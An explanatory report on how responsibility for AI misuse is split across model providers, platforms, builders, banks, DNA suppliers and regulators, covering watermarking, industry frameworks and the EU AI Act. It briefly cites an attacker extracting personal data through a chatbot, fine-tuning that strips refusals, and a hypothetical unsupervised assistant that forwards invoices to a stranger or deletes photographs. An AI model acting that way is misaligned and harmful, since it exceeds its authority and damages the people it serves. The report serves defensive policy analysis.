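*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 image generators and found machine-readable marks in 19 of them (38%). Nearly all the companies that ran both the model and the app marked their images. But in many products built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, the researchers could not detect the watermark. Like the safeguards in a provider's own app, the mark was often missing from third-party products that used the model.

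Anthropic applies its text watermark wherever it offers a supported model, including the API, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so text from the writing assistant for small businesses would carry it. The signed record for files is available only where a platform offers Claude's file generation. In early September 2026, the watermark covered Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working on adding it to older models. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine controls how the software picks each word, so they can leave such a watermark out.

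The European Commission reports that 266 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling AI content by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, which is also open to companies that sell marking tools. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

A mark helps the public only if somebody reads it. The online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five social platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, every platform except Instagram had improved.

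| Platform, March 2026 | AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Incompatible records explain part of the gap. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had recorded the images' AI origin in a part of the file that those three platforms apparently don't read.

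Members of the public can't easily check for themselves whether content came from AI. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled five of them. Anthropic offers a free checker for files, but its text detector is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, so the customer who receives the fake bank message can't use it.

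### From the fake bank message to the payment

The steps between the message and any loss of money protect that customer. The table uses invented numbers to follow 100,000 copies of the message through those steps.

| Step | Who can intervene | What they can do | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal sends 100,000 texts | Mobile networks | Block bulk texts and senders posing as the bank | 40,000 texts arrive |
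| Customers read them | The customers | Distrust the message and call the bank | 400 try to enter their password |
| They open the fake website | Web hosts, browser makers | Take the site down or warn visitors | 200 passwords stolen |
| The criminal tries to log in | The bank | Ask for a second proof of identity | 40 successful logins |
| The criminal orders payments | The bank | Hold unusual payments to new recipients | 10 payments leave |

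After that, the receiving bank may still be able to freeze the money. All these checks work the same way whether a model or a person wrote the text, so improving any of them helps against every route.

Suppose better AI writing doubles the number of customers who believe the message. If nothing else changes, 20 fraudulent payments leave the bank instead of 10. The bank could bring the number back to 10 by halving the share of fraudulent payments it misses, from 25% to 12.5%. That would cost money, and honest customers would probably have more payments delayed.

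The bank's two checks can also fail together. If the criminal phones the 200 customers and persuades 40 of them to read out a login code and approve the payment, neither check stops those 40 payments. At the original rates, eight more payments would go through from the other 160 accounts, making 48 in total. Both checks fail because the customer trusts the caller. A phishing-resistant login would help because it works only on the bank's real website and gives the customer no code to read out.

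### DNA orders, software flaws and abusive images

In biology, the companies that make DNA to order are in a similar position to the bank. A design for a dangerous virus is only information until somebody has the physical material. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026) describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point. A company can verify the customer and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. These checks matter more because models trained on DNA or proteins can't use trained refusals the way a chatbot does, since they process sequences, and a sequence doesn't show why somebody wants it.

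Screening has gaps, partly because it relies heavily on resemblance to known dangers. One study found that existing systems didn't reliably detect harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, though updated systems did substantially better after the researchers disclosed the problem. A supplier can also miss a danger if a buyer splits an order among several companies. Sharing records would help, and systems such as SecureDNA can check a sequence without revealing it. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory bypass the supplier's checks, so their makers would have to build in screening.

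Chan and colleagues report that suppliers' screening practices vary widely and that no binding system verifies them. Strict screening by one supplier therefore offers little protection if a buyer can find another that is less strict.

The equivalent check against hacking is to repair the flaw. A repair blocks an attack whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none, but it protects only the customers who install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds measures for when an attack succeeds. Dividing a network into separate parts limits how far an intruder gets, and offline backups let a company rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. AI can also help defenders. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

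Websites can remove known abusive images by matching uploads against fingerprints that companies share, so one report can lead to removals on many sites. A fingerprint still matches after many routine changes to the image. But a newly generated image has no shared fingerprint until somebody finds and reports it, and image generators can produce new images faster than people can review them. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research in which attackers evaded two widely known fingerprinting systems, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and made harmless images match listed fingerprints. Sites therefore need a way to correct wrongful removals.

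### Sharing warnings between companies

The companies in the fraud example each have different evidence. The AI provider may have detected an account used to write the message and the code for the fake website. Closing the account doesn't recall texts already sent, but the provider can give the site's address to the bank, the mobile networks and the web host. Security specialists call such a detail an indicator, which is something others can search for in their own records, such as a web address, a phone number or a file's fingerprint.

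If the warning lets the host and browser makers prevent 75% of visits instead of 50%, the criminal gets 100 passwords instead of 200, and five payments go through instead of ten, even if the bank's own checks don't improve. The gain depends on speed, because a criminal can move to a new address within hours.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this kind of help "supporting ecosystem mitigations", meaning measures that help others defend themselves. It says developers can share their assessments of possible threats. They can also support defensive work such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens, screening DNA orders or finding flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Finally, they can set up channels for reporting new threats to the authorities and for receiving reports from security researchers. These measures are voluntary, and the Forum gives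 no figures on how often its members take them.

Developers already publish some threat reports, such as Anthropic's on the hacking campaign of September 2025. Other companies can use these reports to look for the same methods, but they need indicators to block a particular attack.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares shared incident reporting to the pooling of accident data by competing aircraft manufacturers. The comparison supports cooperation between rivals, but criminals, unlike mechanical faults, can adapt to a published report. The Forum therefore advises giving defenders enough detail to act without giving attackers instructions. Companies can share the most useful indicators privately and publish the general pattern later. They also need a way to withdraw an indicator, because one wrong address in a shared list could get an innocent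 business blocked on several services at once.

### Does access control matter more than resilience?

Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard for biological AI models because it determines whether later safeguards can be enforced. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up those safeguards.

Their argument is convincing for the developer's own safeguards, but a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a bank can hold a payment, without controlling the model. Access control has also failed to contain many tools. The review cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. For these tools, the remaining checks are mostly outside the model.

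This is why societal resilience matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into four functions: resisting a harm before it happens, keeping essential services running during it, recovering afterwards, and adapting to be less vulnerable next time. For fraud, these could mean teaching customers about fake messages, freezing stolen funds, refunding victims, and redesigning how banks approve payments. The *Singapore Consensus* calls such measures necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult.

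There is little evidence on how well resilience measures work against harms from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its examples from older problems and notes that researchers haven't systematically evaluated many of the measures. The lack of evidence matters less for fraud, where the criminal still has to move money through a bank, than for a new kind of attack. Measures can also fail because they depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

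The choice between restricting models and strengthening other defences should depend on whether people can undo the harm. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and almost any model can write the scam message, so stronger bank checks are likely to achieve more than restricting one model. Nobody can undo the deaths in an epidemic, and Chan and colleagues describe public-health agencies as under-resourced. Restricting a dangerous biological capability is therefore worth more, even if it only delays the capability's spread. The delay also gives people time to improve DNA screening or vaccines.

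### Who pays for these defences?

Resilience can look like a way for AI companies to shift the costs of their products to others. The companies collect the revenue, while banks add staff, hospitals buy backups and customers lose savings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this objection, finding that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks and have limited incentives to invest in resilience.

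Known spending on resilience was small when the report appeared in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had awarded grants totalling up to £4 million, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint fund of $2 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is much larger, but it also covers other causes.

The public would need many of these defences even if every AI company behaved perfectly. Criminals sent fake bank messages before chatbots existed, and nobody can withdraw the open models already in circulation. A bank is better placed than a model provider to stop a payment, but that doesn't mean the bank should bear the whole cost. Governments can fund defences through grants, tax credits and promises to buy them, or use liability and insurance to shift some of the cost to those who create the risk.

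Charging the company whose model caused a particular loss would be difficult, because it may be impossible to tell which model wrote a 25-word text. A general charge on large AI developers would avoid that problem and could pay for shared defences such as DNA screening. But it would raise little from developers that give their models away, and a provider that invested heavily in preventing misuse could pay as much as one that didn't.

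## How do industry frameworks divide responsibility for the layers?

Someone has to run each safeguard, regardless of who pays for it, and when several companies are involved, each may assume that another is doing it. In 2026 two industry groups published schemes for dividing this work, both based on a model that cloud companies had used for years.

### The shared responsibility model

When a business rents computing from a cloud company, the cloud company secures what it runs and the customer secures what it adds. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines has to protect its own operating system, programs and data. If it rents a platform for building applications, the cloud company secures the operating system. If it rents finished software, such as web-based e-mail, it mainly has to manage its accounts and data. A customer that leaves a folder of client records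 open to the public is responsible for that mistake, even though the folder is on the cloud company's disks.

AI complicates this because a third company often supplies the model, whose behaviour depends on training that neither the cloud company nor its customer carried out. Early adaptations, including Microsoft's, divided an AI system into usage, application and platform layers, but did not cover training data or the limits on agents.

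### One accountable party for each activity

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (May 2026) divides an AI system into five parts, which the coalition calls layers. A layer in this sense may contain several safeguards or none.

| Part of the system | What it covers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules for use, legal compliance, staff training | The organisation that deploys the AI |
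| Information | The data that the system may use and keep | That organisation and the model provider |
| Application | Guardrails, checks on inputs and outputs, connections to tools | The application builder and, for agents, the supplier of the agent software |
| Platform | Computing, hosting, access controls | The cloud platform and the model provider |
| Model provider | Training, testing, documenting known weaknesses | The model provider |

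The main rule is that exactly one party is accountable for the result of each activity, though other companies can do the work or support it. For example, when a builder fine-tunes a model, the model provider is accountable. This gives the provider a reason to test whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

Several companies can still be accountable for one incident, but dividing responsibility shows each of them what it has to fix. The coalition gives the example of an attacker who gets a customer service chatbot to reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for how easily the model followed the attacker's instructions, and the platform for keeping different customers' systems apart. The builder is responsible for the chatbot's guardrails and its access to the data, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding which data the chatbot could reach.

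For agents, accountability depends on how independently the agent works.

| How the agent works | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|
| A person starts each action | The user or the user's organisation |
| A person approves the plan or supervises the work | The application builder |
| The agent works alone, and people handle exceptions or review the results afterwards | The builder and the supplier of the agent software, jointly |

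The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) gives the example of a financial company that uses an agent to negotiate contracts with its suppliers. The company sets the business rules and decides when a person must step in, the agent's builder turns those rules into guardrails, and the software vendor runs the engine that coordinates the agent's steps. The three companies should know in advance what each is responsible for if the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept.

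Making two companies jointly accountable for agents that work without human supervision breaks the coalition's own rule. A contract could fix this by making only one of them accountable. The coalition recommends contract clauses on accountability for the most independent agents, and monthly tests of the emergency stop, but it doesn't require the contract to name a single accountable company.

### 247 controls and five roles

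*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the scheme of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The scheme starts from 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas. Each objective is a short statement of a goal, such as checking a model's outputs or recording incidents.

The alliance divides these objectives among five roles: the cloud service provider, the model provider, the orchestrated service provider (which links models and tools into a service for others), the application provider (which builds the application) and the AI customer. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* noted that in the first version some controls had one owner and others were shared, as in the cloud model.

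The division is clearest where only one company can do the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) exempt builders from hardening the model against attacks, because that requires access to the model's weights. Elsewhere, the guidelines often contain the same instructions for every role. For example, all of their instructions to builders on logging what users type also apply to the other four roles.

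The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an Agent Owner to the five roles because those roles don't settle who is accountable for an agent that works by itself, remembers earlier sessions, passes tasks to other agents or uses another organisation's tools. The Agent Owner has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does.

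The two schemes disagree most sharply over who is accountable for an agent's behaviour. Suppose the mailbox assistant, working unsupervised, forwards a company's invoices to a stranger. The coalition would hold the builder and the supplier of the agent software jointly accountable, while the alliance would hold the Agent Owner accountable. With a single accountable owner, the injured company knows whom to approach. But if that owner is a small business that only switched the assistant on, the companies able to fix the flaw have less reason to do so. The coalition's scheme places accountability closer to those who can fix the flaw, but the builder and the supplier may blame each other.

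### A harassment campaign through a shop's chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop with six employees builds a chatbot for questions about deliveries. It uses a model that a cloud platform hosts, and visitors don't need to log in. The chatbot normally gives 200 answers a day. One weekend a stranger uses it to write 3,000 abusive messages about a local journalist and posts them on a social network from newly created accounts. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

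The shop is both the builder and the organisation deploying the AI, so it has two sets of duties in each scheme.

| Task | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The model provider answers for the model's own safety systems, the shop for the chatbot's | The shop checks inputs and outputs, the model provider hardens the model |
| Detect | The platform monitors usage, and whoever runs the model monitors its outputs | Every company logs and monitors inputs and outputs, and the shop also looks for a rise in complaints |
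| Stop | The shop controls visitors' access and follows its incident plan | The shop blocks access or switches the chatbot off |
| Report | The platform gives notice of incidents on its side, and the shop's incident plan covers the rest | The shop reports harmful outputs and notifies suppliers, customers and authorities as contracts and laws require |

Both schemes fit this case badly, although on paper they assign every task to someone. The coalition concentrates on the security of AI systems and excludes "hateful or abusive content" and the generation of phishing messages from its scope. Its tables therefore apply to the harassment and the fake bank message only by analogy.

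The tables also differ on who is responsible for the filter that might have blocked the abuse. One makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and moderation. Another makes the builder accountable for the application's safety systems, and the coalition lists output filtering among the builder's tasks. A filter on the shop's chatbot fits both descriptions. If the shop relies on the first table and the provider on the second, neither adds the filter.

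The coalition also puts the end user and the deploying organisation in a single column. This suits a company whose own staff use the AI, but here the user is the stranger, who won't follow the shop's rules or report a problem.

The alliance asks builders to block "unwanted behaviour" as their own policies and the law define it, which is broad enough to cover harassment. But the examples of bad input in its guidelines for builders come from attacks on software. The guidelines also tell builders to judge an incident's severity partly by how many users it affects, and to report outputs that led to "user harm". The journalist has never used the chatbot, so the number of affected users would be zero. A shop that follows the guidelines sensibly would count everyone its chatbot's output harmed, whether or not they were customers.

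### What each party needs to know from the others

The journalist and the social network will probably discover the harassment first, but neither scheme gives them a role. Each company in the supply chain has a different part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can know | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | What the chatbot is for, and the full conversations if it logs them | Warnings from the platform and model provider, examples of the messages from the journalist |
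| The platform | That use of the shop's access key has risen from 200 answers a day to 1,700 | A contact who replies at weekends, and whether the shop is holding a sale |
| The model provider | How the model handles abusive requests, and perhaps similar abuse in other products | The chatbot's purpose, a code for each visitor, confirmed examples of abuse that got through |
| The social network | The posts, the accounts and the complaints | Copies of the chatbot's output to compare with the posts |

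The alliance covers some of these exchanges. It asks each company to keep an inventory of its suppliers and customers with contact details, and asks builders to pass on information such as the model version when an incident needs investigating. It also asks each company to keep its incident records in a separate, secure store. That protects confidential material, but the companies can combine their evidence only if they share it, so their contracts should state what they will share and how fast.

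The stranger works over a weekend, so if the platform e-mails the shop on Saturday and an employee reads the message on Monday, the campaign is already over. A limit that the shop set in advance would work with no employee on duty. A cap of 500 answers a day would have held the total to 1,000, but customers would have lost the chatbot once the stranger had used up the day's answers. A limit of 20 answers per visitor per day would hardly have affected other customers, and the stranger would have had to appear as 75 different visitors each day to run the same campaign.

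### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of its use

The model provider knows the model, but only the builder knows its intended use, so neither can judge alone whether a product is safe.

A model's provider and the business that deploys it can each know things the other doesn't. Suppose a user asks for twenty insults aimed at a named person. In a tool for scriptwriters, the insults might belong to a scene, but no customer of a furniture shop needs them to arrange a delivery. The shop knows this without any expertise in AI, but it doesn't know how often the model complies with such requests or whether a recent update changed that. The provider can measure the model's behaviour across thousands of abusive prompts, but it may not know that the text will appear in a delivery chatbot.

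Audits tend to follow the same split. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) focus providers' risk assessments on training data, bias and robustness, and builders' on integration, input and output checks, and user protection. Both assessments could go well without anyone sending an abusive request to the finished chatbot, if the provider tested the model without the shop's instructions and the shop tried only ordinary questions about sofas.

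The alliance partly anticipates this by telling builders to name someone responsible for security across all the components, separately from the owners of each one. That person still needs information from the provider. The coalition expects providers to publish model cards, which describe a model's tests, intended uses and limitations, but the shop can't learn from a general description how its own chatbot will respond. It would help more if the provider supplied abusive test requests and the shop ran them on the finished product and reported the failures to the provider. A platform could automate this for customers that lack the skill. The provider would have reason to restrict access to the test requests, because attackers could learn from them too.

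The argument doesn't apply in every case. A provider can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent without knowing anything about the product, since hardly any ordinary product needs the answer. A builder whose chatbot can only return prewritten replies needs to know little about the model. Knowledge of both the model and the product is needed for requests that are harmless in one product and harmful in another, including most requests that involve harassment or fraud.

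### Voluntary rules, largely written by suppliers

Neither group can punish a company that ignores its scheme. The coalition says its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts. It advises companies to write the division of responsibility into their supplier contracts. A large bank might be able to negotiate such terms, but a furniture shop has to accept a cloud platform's standard ones.

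Suppliers also had a large part in writing the coalition's framework. The Coalition for Secure AI lists contributions from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, and the reviewers included people with Google and Amazon addresses. The framework makes model providers accountable for the model's susceptibility to injected instructions and for content filtering, so it doesn't fully fit the pattern one might expect, in which suppliers push duties onto their customers. But suppliers risk little by accepting accountability when there is no penalty for failing. The Cloud Security Alliance has a different interest, since it offers training and certification and gains if more companies adopt its controls.

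Bregkou compares the 247 objectives with the EU's AI Act and finds that 50 have a full counterpart in the Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. She attributes the gaps to matters the Act doesn't cover, such as data centre security. The comparison shows how far the controls go beyond the Act, but not how much of the Act a company would satisfy by adopting them.

### Does naming an owner make a safeguard work?

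Controls can fail even when a company has named an owner for each one. The cloud platforms presumably had people in charge of the input filters that Palo Alto Networks tested, but one filter missed almost half of the harmful prompts.

The coalition asks for evidence as well as names, including reports from people who tried to break the system and results of emergency stop tests. Much of the other evidence is policies, certificates and design descriptions, which can show that somebody planned a safeguard but not how much abuse it lets through. The alliance asks companies to measure how long they take to detect and respond to incidents. This is more informative, but the objective sets no target, so a company that took nine days to detect an incident could report that figure and meet the objective.

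Outside checking is optional too. At the first level of the alliance's assurance programme, a company answers a questionnaire about itself and publishes the result in a registry. The second level requires a third-party audit. An auditor is more likely to find a missing filter, but would still need to test the shop's chatbot with abusive requests to learn whether an existing filter works.

Small builders are the least able to do this work. The alliance's questionnaire has 320 questions, which would take one person two working weeks at 15 minutes each. The coalition suggests a governance committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five parts of the system, which would need all six of the shop's employees unless some took several roles. Many of the controls won't matter to a delivery chatbot, but the shop may not know enough to tell which ones do.

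The shop could instead buy a finished chatbot. Under the coalition's scheme, the vendor would then be responsible for the application's design, safety systems and standing instructions, and the shop mainly for its own data, settings and rules for use. This suits a small business better than setting up a committee, and the vendor can spread the cost of the work over many customers. But one badly filtered product could expose hundreds of shops to the same abuse, so each shop should ask the vendor how the chatbot performed against abusive requests and how to switch it off outside office hours.

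## What does the law require of each party when a model is misused downstream?

Laws can impose fines and require compensation, which the voluntary frameworks can't, but they leave large gaps. The European Union (EU) sets duties in advance for model providers and for products with risky purposes. The United States mostly relies on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Neither has many rules for the ordinary case, in which a person uses someone else's product to write a fake bank message or harass a journalist.

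### What a model provider owes the companies that build on its model

The EU's AI Act treats models and finished products separately. It uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks, and the company that offers one has duties whichever products the model ends up in. The Act calls the finished product an "AI system", and a company that launches one under its own name is its provider. The furniture shop that built its own chatbot is therefore the chatbot's provider.

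The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. Article 53 requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give builders enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.

The last duty matters most for misuse. An annex lists the minimum information it requires, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and instructions for integrating it. The list doesn't include how often the model complies with abusive requests, so the shop could receive everything listed and still not know how its chatbot would respond to a user who asks for insults. The general duty to explain the model's limitations arguably covers this, though not explicitly.

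Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model against attackers, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

These duties cover risks from the model's downstream use as well as its development. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider must address that risk even if the request comes through another company's product. A single harassment campaign is too small to fall under these duties. The provider also has to keep track of serious incidents, but the Act doesn't oblige the builder of an ordinary chatbot to tell the model provider about them. The reporting gap that the Center for American Progress found in Snapchat's chatbot is therefore still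 legal.

### When a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest product duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control the safety of a medical device. The classification depends on what the system is for, so the writing assistant for small businesses is not high-risk merely because a criminal could use it for fraud.

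Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes another company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If a recruitment agency buys the writing assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, for example, the agency takes on the provider's duties for that version, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

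The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, requires the original provider to give the agency technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and provide access for testing. This would give the agency much of the information about the model that a builder normally lacks.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Cautious providers have good reason to add one, and the agency would then have to meet its duties without the original provider's help.

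A separate rule covers companies, probably including cloud platforms, that supply a model, tool or service for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. This rule has no opt-out. It exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. A company that builds a credit-scoring product on downloaded Kimi weights would therefore need a written agreement with Moonshot, which may not know that the company exists. The amendment contains no guidance on how to reach such an agreement.

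Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But Article 25 applies only from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a builder gets this help only if it can negotiate for it.

### Fine-tuning and the compute threshold

Someone who alters a model could in principle become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the person can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

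This threshold is far above what it takes to weaken a model's safeguards. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the job needs

6 × 10¹² × 10⁵ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is more than five million times as much. Yet in research that Bengio and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. Someone who reverses unlearning this way and republishes the model would almost certainly not count as a model provider.

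The rule could be read more strictly. Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes it does when the compute used exceeds the threshold. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could greatly change its risk while using very little compute. But the Commission would have to depart from its own threshold to act on that basis.

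The threshold does spare thousands of ordinary builders from paperwork. A company that trains a model to follow its house style shouldn't have to document the whole model. Even when a company's changes exceed the threshold, its duties generally cover only those changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

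A builder can also become responsible for a model without altering it. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a builder that puts the developer's model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider.

### Open models under the AI Act

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities and builders, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights are public. Charging for commercial use disqualifies a model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Alibaba's restrictions on commercial use of its largest Qwen model would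 therefore probably disqualify it.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The strongest open models are likely to be in that group, so their developers have to assess and reduce the risks like other developers of such models. They have to do most of that work before release, because they can't monitor the copies afterwards.

### The EU's ban on systems that make abusive images

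One new rule in the AI Act comes close to requiring defence in depth. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and foreseeably produce such images without significant technical modification.

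The omnibus gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to bypass the safeguards in foreseeable ways. After launch, the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report to it.

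The ban applies to AI systems, so the builder of a photo app that uses someone else's model has to show that the safeguards are adequate. The builder can add filters and a reporting button but can't clean the model's training data, so it has to choose a model whose developer has done so or compensate with its own safeguards. Breaking the ban carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

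A company that merely uses a badly protected system breaks the ban only if it does so in order to make such images.

A developer isn't responsible for images that users can make only after a "significant technical modification". The meaning of that phrase matters a lot for open models. If fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is enough to make such images, people will disagree about whether that is significant. The omnibus requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, and mentions open-source releases, but it doesn't specify how easy the safeguards may be to remove.

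### Who enforces the AI Act?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Model providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

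Withdrawal would work well for a model that runs on its provider's servers, but not for published weights that people have already downloaded.

A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider is breaking the EU AI Act, for instance by withholding information about the model's limitations. This right may be more useful than builders realise, because even a small business that can't negotiate with a large AI company, such as a furniture shop, can use it.

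Since the July amendments, the AI Office has also been the sole supervisor of most products whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other products. The AI Office would investigate abuse of OpenAI's own ChatGPT, while a national authority would investigate the same abuse in a third-party product built on the same OpenAI model. Each authority, like each company, starts with only part of the evidence. The two authorities have to cooperate, and a national authority that can't get information about a model while investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

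### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines, but none of that money goes to the victim. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers compensation. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

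The Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

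The maker of a product and the maker of a defective component, including software, can both be liable. If the shop's chatbot is defective because of the model inside it, a victim could claim the full amount from either the shop or the model provider. The one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The model provider can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the shop's design or instructions. Neither can use its terms of service to escape liability to the victim.

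According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it becomes liable, except for damage caused by a part it didn't change. This rule makes the legal position of someone who strips a model's safeguards and sells access to the result clearer than the compute threshold does.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the harm. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in a defective product and injures someone, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. As long as the manufacturer controls the software, it remains responsible for defects in updates it supplies and for failing to supply security updates. This rule about updates fits a hosted model well, because its provider can change it every week.

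It is harder to say whether deliberate misuse shows that a product is defective. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The Directive's examples are an inattentive machine operator and a child, and fraud is unlike either case. A victim would have a stronger argument that the public is entitled to expect a furniture shop's chatbot not to write 3,000 abusive messages for anyone who asks.

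The type of damage excludes many cases before that argument even starts.

| Example | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A customer loses money to the fake bank message | No, it doesn't cover purely financial loss |
| The journalist develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, if the chatbot was defective and caused it |
| An assistant forwards a company's invoices to a stranger | No, only individuals can claim, and a leak alone doesn't count |
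| An assistant deletes a person's private photographs | Yes, if the assistant was defective and caused the loss |

National law may still allow other claims, usually with proof of fault.

An individual would usually find it very difficult to prove a defect in an AI model, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely.

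Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A builder that uses such software in a commercial product is liable for the defects, and the victim can't claim against the developer. It is debatable whether a company such as Moonshot gives away its weights "outside a commercial activity", since it also sells access to its models.

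### US state laws on frontier models and autonomous AI

The leading US state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, regulate developers but impose few duties on builders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

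The Californian law can cover downstream misuse, but only where there is a catastrophic risk, meaning that the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, so a victim can't sue under the law. A builder that doesn't train frontier models has no duties under the law.

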